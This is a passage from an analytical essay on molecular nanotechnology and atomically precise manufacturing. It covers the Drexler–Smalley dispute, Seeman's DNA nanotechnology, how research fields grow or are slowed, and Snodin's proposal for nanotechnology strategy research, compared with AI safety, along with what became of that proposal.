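The best-known clash was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had been one of the initiative's most persuasive witnesses in Congress. Smalley argued that a molecular assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, that the fingers would not fit, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes work without such fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked what chemistry a dry machine would use. Drexler told GiveWell that such criticisms misread him. He regards literal building "atom by atom" as an inaccurate popular version of his idea, and he says that APM does not include a machine that can make any possible object.

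*Chemical & Engineering News*, a magazine for chemists, published their exchange on 1 December 2003. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine about technology and society, concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. As the critic of *Nanosystems* pointed out to Snodin, the lack of a refutation is weak evidence. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that besides the science, the two men were contesting what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it, which affected funding and legislation. The exchange is very unlikely to have decided that year's legislation, though, because President Bush signed an act authorising another $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years just two days after it appeared.

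In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In both fields, advocates sought public attention before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in the most closely related established fields. Those scientists, who would have been the new fields' most natural recruits, resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. They then worked to keep the newcomers out.

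The order of events mostly fits this explanation. Drexler's 1981 paper came before his popular book, but his detailed technical treatment, *Nanosystems*, appeared six years after the book. Muehlhauser himself was very unsure that any of this made much difference. He allowed that the doubtful feasibility of molecular assemblers might entirely explain the slow growth. If so, the same problem caused both the pushback and the lack of prototypes, and more tact would not have solved it.

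Scientific pushback may also simply follow attention. "No scientific pushback" was the only factor Snodin found that tended to get worse as the others improved, though its average correlation with them was only –0.08. That is too close to zero to be strong evidence, but the history also fits this explanation, since scientists had little reason to attack Drexler until he was famous.

RNA vaccines show that a field can recover from scientists' doubts. In the mid-1990s, injected RNA had deadly side effects in animals, and many researchers decided that the field was not worth funding. Two scientists solved the problem after about a decade of work. They had a specific fault to fix and could test whether their solution worked. Drexler's critics, by contrast, doubted his whole design, and nobody could build enough of it to prove them wrong.

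### Seeman's twenty years

DNA nanotechnology is the most useful comparison because it began at almost the same time. In 1980 its founder, Ned Seeman, was a crystallographer at the State University of New York at Albany with no graduate students and doubtful prospects of tenure. He thought of designing branched pieces of DNA that would assemble themselves into crystals, published the idea in 1982, and showed by experiment in 1983 that he could make the branches. According to Jonoska and Winfree (2023), in *Visions of DNA Nanotechnology at 40 for the Next 40*, a memorial volume for Seeman, other researchers largely ignored the 1982 paper for decades. Seeman's laboratory was so empty that he did the early experiments with a postdoctoral researcher at another university.

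He kept producing results anyway. In 1991 he and a student made a cube from ten DNA strands, which took about a year. In 1998 he and Erik Winfree reported flat arrays of DNA tiles. By 2006 a method called DNA origami could make a far larger structure of about 200 strands in roughly a week. More than 100 laboratories were working on DNA nanotechnology by 2017.

Snodin and Kinniment describe a lone champion who "plugged away for 20 years" until the tools were good enough to produce exciting results, which then drew in other groups. This seems broadly right, but one of the results they list, DNA origami, arrived five years after their date of 2001. Snodin chose that date partly because the National Nanotechnology Initiative had just begun. The Initiative may therefore have helped this neighbouring field, though it largely failed to benefit Drexler.

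Seeman's patience clearly mattered, but his problem was also easier to divide up than Drexler's, so behaving more like Seeman might not have been enough for Drexler. With existing chemistry, Seeman could make a junction, then a cube, then an array, and other people could copy and improve each prototype. Drexler's stiff machines offered few such intermediate products. Seeman's field also progressed without reaching its original goal, since as of 2017 researchers had still not finished the crystals he wanted for holding proteins in place.

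Snodin noticed that the fields in which individuals persisted for years with little support, such as clean meat and DNA nanotechnology, had comparatively modest aims. The fields with the most ambitious aims (AI, fusion and quantum computing) all attracted military or other strategic interest early on. Molecular nanotechnology had a very ambitious aim but, for the most part, only a few determined supporters.

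The two fields overlap, however. DNA is one of the main materials on the soft path, so Seeman's structures could count as early APM prototypes if the boundary were drawn more broadly. The record also stops in 2020, so it leaves out recent microscope work at CBN Nano Technologies that would probably meet the study's loose definition of a prototype.

### Building a field or slowing one

Snodin wanted to use these findings for differential technological development, which means trying to speed up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Someone who knows how fields grow can use that knowledge to speed a field up or slow it down.

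Snodin took the number of factors as a slight reason to doubt that there is one key thing to do when building a field. He thought broad support, or attention to whichever conditions are missing, might work better. Muehlhauser is more encouraging about the usual methods, writing that funding workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres often works. He thought that $10–20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s had probably played a major part in turning bioethics into a field that transformed medical ethics.

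Snodin's data can't show that funding, designs, prototypes or practical work cause success, because they tend to appear at around the same time and in an order that varies from field to field. Funding might lead to prototypes, or promising prototypes might attract funding.

A self-sustaining field isn't necessarily a good one, either. A commenter on the study pointed out that companies might fund a field heavily to bias its researchers, for example to avoid regulation. Such a field could easily meet the definition of self-sustaining, since it has plenty of funders, and still do less good than a small one that depends on a few people with better aims. Funders had a milder influence when researchers rushed to relabel older work as nanotechnology, which changed what they called their work without necessarily corrupting it.

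The same results might also suggest ways to slow a dangerous field. No field in the study took off without risk-tolerant funding, so withholding that funding might hold a field back, even though supplying it does not guarantee success. Discouraging early prototypes might also work. But the evidence for slowing a field is even weaker than the evidence for building one, because it comes from two failures, and nobody is known to have caused either deliberately.

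Cryonics is a case where people did try to hold a field back. According to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist and so not an impartial source, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, changed their society's bylaws to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Cryonics stayed tiny but survived, and the cryonicists built their own vessels. Muehlhauser could not tell how much the campaign had slowed the field, since most scientists doubted that cryonics would work anyway.

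## The case for early strategy work, and the comparison with AI

The evidence on feasibility and timing is thin, but Snodin thought a few people should work on nanotechnology strategy. His argument in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* has four steps. Advanced nanotechnology could have dramatic effects, which might raise or lower existential risk. There is a small but real chance (he estimates 1–2%) that it arrives within about 20 years even if TAI doesn't come first. Very little good work exists on how to handle it, and progress seems possible.

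Snodin considered the objection that the first two steps only reflect how little anyone has looked, and that a bit more study might make early arrival seem so unlikely that nobody need work on the subject. He replied that this is a reason to do that study first rather than ignore the area. The critic of *Nanosystems* put the chance of early arrival below 1 in 10,000 and called full-time effort premature. Snodin answered that it would be valuable to convince him or major funders that the chance was so low, and that he might be very keen to support work to do this.

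The fourth step is the weakest. Snodin admitted that tangible interventions were "notably absent". He argued that so few people had explored the area that nobody could rule out easy gains, and that altruists had time to prepare advice for critical moments later because the world was paying little attention. That is a fair reason to look for useful interventions, but it doesn't show that any exist.

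### Could the work wait?

An obvious objection to early strategy work is that it could wait until somebody starts making real progress. Snodin expected a long period of development with clear warning signs. He thought the field would typically come to look a bit like AI, with prominent companies working alongside many academics. Even a secret government project would probably leave traces, he thought, because the relevant academics would suddenly stop publishing. The five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 investigation similarly thought a dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching closely, unless it came from a secret crash programme.

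Snodin answered that some of the work probably has to happen in sequence. Someone has to develop the basic concepts before others can use them, and newcomers need time to learn the subject, so a funder who waits can't make up all the lost years by hiring more people. He was very uncertain how much of the work was sequential. He also thought people already working on the problem when progress picks up might have more influence.

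Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, give another reason for starting early. A young field is easier to govern because few scientists have built careers on it and few institutions depend on it, but it is also harder to assess because nobody yet knows the important details. This trade-off is called the Collingridge dilemma, after a 1980 work on the control of technology. Umbrello and Baum conclude that whatever people can learn early is especially valuable.

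Snodin's expectation of ample warning is also in tension with the second step of his argument, which concerns arrival by 2040. The long, visible build-up he expected applies to the median case, which he put around 2110. As he noted, if the technology arrives within 20 years, progress will probably have been surprisingly fast. Going by his guess about past progress, reaching APM by 2040 would require an average pace about 17 times faster than before, so the warning period would be shortest in the cases that made him want to start early.

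Snodin's compromise was to put relatively little into foundational work, monitor progress carefully, and be ready to move many more people into the area if progress speeds up. This seems sensible if the chance of early arrival is anywhere near 1%. If the critic's figure is closer to the truth, monitoring alone would probably be enough.

### Three projects

Snodin's first proposed project was to ask what people would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032, then ten years away. The date was meant to make people be specific about a problem that is easy to discuss vaguely, and was not a forecast. He wanted to find out where well-informed people agreed. Their answers might point to something worth doing immediately, and would otherwise provide a plan to keep in reserve.

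Another project was to forecast the technology's effects separately. Researchers would decide which effects of complex APM matter most, work out each one's technical requirements, and then estimate dates from past trends and their understanding of the engineering. In a May 2022 interview with the longtermist newsletter Future Matters, Snodin said the first products would probably be nanoscale or need little material. He thought a better computer would be far easier to make than a self-sufficient replicator. Cheap computing could therefore arrive well before the technology meets his definition of consequential APM, and a single arrival date would not show that gap.

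He also suggested tracking warning signs by identifying the most relevant research areas, the leading groups, the main bottlenecks and the breakthroughs that would remove them. The forecasts and monitoring would help funders decide when to move people from other problems. Shvydun and colleagues describe APM's applications as scattered across specialised fields with no unified discipline, so a monitor would have to follow several fields at once.

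None of these projects would directly make anyone safer. For that, Snodin suggested speeding up particular areas of research that promote safety, advising governments on how to regulate and monitor the technology, or steering its development as a major early investor or founder. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could restrict each nanofactory to a range of products that excludes weapons. This might stop an ordinary owner from making a bomb, but it would do little to restrain a government that builds its own nanofactories.

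### How strategy work could do harm

Snodin thought people should not try to speed up advanced nanotechnology for now. Its effects could be very good or very bad, and waiting might reveal which. Acceleration might also be hard to reverse, because visible progress attracts interest, which leads to more research and progress. He told Future Matters he would guess that the technology would be bad overall if it arrived in 2025, though this was very unclear. He was still somewhat confused about which kinds of acceleration would be harmful, and thought some might be harmless.

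His suggestion of becoming a major early investor is in some tension with this, because an investor who wants a say in how a company develops nanotechnology has to fund that development. The investment makes more sense once progress is already rapid and the investor's money adds little to its speed.

If accelerating the technology is bad, then hyping it is bad too. The subject gets so little attention that a few enthusiastic people could noticeably increase it. Snodin particularly warned against emphasising military uses, since this might push development towards weapons. Strategic interest helped several of the most ambitious other fields grow quickly, which supports this worry.

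Research findings can also be information hazards, which are true information that can cause harm when it spreads. A careful map of the technical steps to nanotechnology helps forecasters estimate when it might arrive, but it also helps anyone who wants to build it. Studies of how research fields grow have the same problem. Secrecy has drawbacks too, since outsiders can't correct work they never see, and Snodin found that talking to people who wanted faster development was often very helpful. He suggested that funders could ask researchers not to share their work outside a trusted circle without approval from particular people, but he didn't offer a general rule.

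The problem came up in practice when 80,000 Hours published its profile of APM in August 2022 for readers unfamiliar with effective altruism. A commenter asked whether anyone had weighed the possible harm of publishing it for that audience. Someone replied that they had, but gave no details.

Bad advice to governments is another risk. A policy that looks good after a shallow investigation might turn out to be harmful and hard to undo. After a poor experience, officials might not listen again. Poor early concepts could also hold the field back.

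Finally, a researcher might wrongly decide that acceleration is good and act alone. Snodin referred to the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take an irreversible step and the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if nearly everyone else thinks it is a mistake. He wanted researchers who had good judgement and a network of people who would tell them when they were wrong. He also accepted that people might one day correctly conclude that faster progress was a good idea.

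A commenter from NanoLab had already reached that conclusion and argued for an "aggressive (but of course risk-aware)" strategy of developing APM quickly for the benefit of humanity. A reader named Michael replied that this was probably a bad idea at the moment, that more research should come first, and that anyone proposing to accelerate a powerful technology should stay open to changing their mind. After the commenter accused longtermists of wanting to study nanotechnology in secret while dismissing the lives it could save, and joked about ending up on a kill list, a moderator intervened.

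The accusation rests on a misreading of Snodin, who listed better medicine, cheap energy and general wealth among the possible benefits. But if the technology would save lives, delaying it would do harm, and his three reasons for waiting don't include an estimate of that harm. His case depends on giving great weight to the long-term future, where a permanent catastrophe would do far more damage than a few decades' delay. Someone who doesn't share that view could reasonably want to go faster.

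### How much effort, and who agreed

Snodin wanted two or three people each spending at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years, and perhaps 4 full-time equivalents (FTE) within five. He thought longtermists in effective altruism had provided 0–0.5 FTE at any given time over the previous five years. Outside the movement, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes APM, had perhaps another 0.2–0.6 FTE.

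Snodin's proposal would have cost far less than he thought the world was spending on building the technology. In its December 2022 review of Snodin's team, Rethink Priorities counted 54.5 months of full-time research work over 11 months at a total cost of about $721,000, or roughly $160,000 per full-time person per year. At that rate, the first stage would have cost at least $160,000–240,000 a year and the second about $640,000.

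Open Philanthropy had been more hesitant in 2015. It thought policy research might have limited impact, and might be better delayed, until experts agreed more on whether APM was feasible and when it might come. The alternatives it listed included meetings to build that agreement and monitoring progress. Snodin's position was partly similar, since two of his three projects were about forecasting and monitoring. The main difference is that he thought people could usefully plan before the experts agreed. Decades of argument about Drexler's designs have not produced a settled answer, so waiting for consensus could mean waiting until someone builds a working machine.

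Umbrello and Baum asked whether society should fund the development of APM at all. They wrote its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

Here G is the value for general wealth, ε for the environment, M for military affairs, Σ for other surveillance, A for AI, S for space travel and X for everything else. They judged the effects on wealth, the environment and space travel to be positive, the effect on AI to be negative, and the effect on surveillance to be ambiguous. The military effects could be good or bad, since APM might help with nuclear disarmament but also make it easier for rogue actors to commit violence. They thought the environmental benefit might be the largest term, which suggested that APM would be good overall, but they did not quantify any of the terms and drew no definitive conclusion. They were more confident that any development should go together with effective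 governance.

The total leans positive, but this could easily change. Much of the environmental benefit comes from cheap solar power, including enough to run machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Snodin's price limit is too high to make ordinary solar cells cheaper, so the benefit requires a price much closer to Drexler's $1 per kilogram. Umbrello and Baum also count everyone who will ever live, so even a small change in the risk of extinction through weapons or AI could outweigh a large climate benefit.

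80,000 Hours was the most favourable in 2022. It rated the problem "Potentially top depending on fit" and wanted at least two or three people working on it full time, up to twice the minimum implied by Snodin's three-year target. However, its profile of the problem relied heavily on his post. By December 2025 the rating had become "Sometimes recommended". The rest of the text had barely changed, so the new rating may reflect a change in the site's labels more than a change of opinion.

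### The comparison with AI

Snodin described his subject to Future Matters as "like AI safety, but for nanotechnology", with perhaps a bit less emphasis on risk. The interviewer pointed out that Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing existential risk discussed nanotechnology more than AI or biotechnology, whereas Toby Ord's later book *The Precipice* gave it a single page. Snodin attributed much of this change to nanotechnology moving very slowly and AI surprisingly fast, though he thought a few influential people might also have happened to take more interest in AI. He said the number of people working on nanotechnology "shouldn't be zero", though he didn't think it should be as high as the number working on AI.

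Baum, in *May Newsletter* (2018), was also struck by how little attention APM received compared with AI and geoengineering. If a problem is real, an extra researcher adds more when few others are working on it, but APM was neglected partly because so little was happening.

The case of AI also suggests that people can have little time to respond even when progress is visible. AI has developed very publicly, with regular product releases and many standard tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. AI models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Even people following this progress had less than two years to respond to that particular change. Nanotechnology might develop more slowly because researchers have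 to build physical equipment, but warning signs would still need to come early enough for people to act on them.

Snodin expected methods and findings from AI governance and biosecurity to carry over to nanotechnology to some extent, since people in all three areas are trying to make a powerful new technology go well. This seems right for forecasting, monitoring and policy work, but less so for technical safety research. Much technical AI safety research is about systems that pursue unintended goals, while Drexler told Open Philanthropy that factory-style APM carries no risk of large unintended physical consequences and that dangerous products would have to be made deliberately. He knew of no technical safety agenda for APM like those already proposed for AI. If he is right about the risks, arms control is probably the closer comparison.

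The two technologies also differ in how clearly people can picture the finished product. In 2022 Snodin wrote that APM was arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than current machine learning was for artificial general intelligence. As a guess about which approach would get closer to its goal, this has held up poorly. Machine learning systems have passed expert baselines in one area after another, with rapid progress continuing through 2026, while APM has produced some impressive work with single molecules.

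The remark was odd given Snodin's own estimates. He thought consequential APM was probably impossible and that advanced nanotechnology, if it came by 2040, probably wouldn't look like complex APM, which would make the blueprint a poor one. The remark is more defensible as a claim about how well each technology can be analysed before it is built. *Nanosystems* describes specific bearings and arms that a physicist can criticise decades before anyone could build the factory, whereas researchers learn much of what an AI model can do by testing it after training. AI development since 2022 has shown that engineers can make a great deal of progress without a blueprint.

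The order in which nanotechnology and TAI arrive may matter most. Snodin thought nanotechnology strategy would probably be much less useful if TAI came first, because it is hard to plan for a world that TAI has already transformed. On his figures, if nanotechnology arrives by 2040, there is a 60–75% chance that TAI comes first. Assuming a 50% chance of TAI by 2040 raises that to about 90%. On Snodin's assumption, then, faster AI progress makes it less worthwhile to plan separately for nanotechnology, even though it could bring the technology sooner.

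Snodin wasn't confident in the assumption, and the case for the work is stronger without it. For example, people might decide in advance which uses of nanotechnology an advanced AI should not pursue. He also mentioned an argument for wanting transformative AI to arrive before nanotechnology: if humanity survives the arrival of AI, the AI could help make nanotechnology go well, so there is little reason to face the dangers of nanotechnology before then.

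Snodin ranked nanotechnology strategy a bit below AI safety, AI governance and biological risk for a researcher about equally good at all four. He thought the field needed only a few people and could find them among those better suited to nanotechnology than to the other problems, such as chemists and physicists, so someone equally good at everything should go where more people are needed. A person with a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology might sensibly choose differently, and Snodin told Future Matters that his own background was partly why he took up the subject.

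### What became of the programme

The effort Snodin proposed did not develop at Rethink Priorities. When he published the post in May 2022, he expected to spend about a quarter of his time on nanotechnology over the next year, but thought there was perhaps a 50% chance he would spend hardly any. According to Rethink Priorities' December 2022 review, his first project there was finishing the work he had begun at the Future of Humanity Institute. From April to September 2022 he spent most of his time on Pathfinder, a project he co-founded to help mid-career professionals find high-impact work. He also compiled the reading list with Buhl.

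The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders were major donors to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. The team's leader, Linch Zhang, estimated that the collapse and falling technology shares had cut the movement's funds to about a quarter of their level at the start of the year. That would have made a new field harder to fund, but it doesn't explain why Snodin stopped, because he had moved to Pathfinder months earlier. A commenter under the August profile from 80,000 Hours already believed that he was not doing APM work and had no particular plans to.

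Snodin later led the team and wrote its strategy for April to October 2023. The team planned to spend 65% of its time helping to start new longtermist projects, 25% on broad strategic questions and 10% on whatever else came up (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Nanotechnology appears in the strategy only as an example of past work. In June the team narrowed its project launches for the year to AI, because most of the promising ideas it had found were about AI.

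Snodin later worked as a project manager at the UK AI Security Institute and as a contractor for METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. He now leads model evaluations at SaferAI. These evaluations track how close AI is to being dangerous, which is roughly what his third project would have done for nanotechnology.
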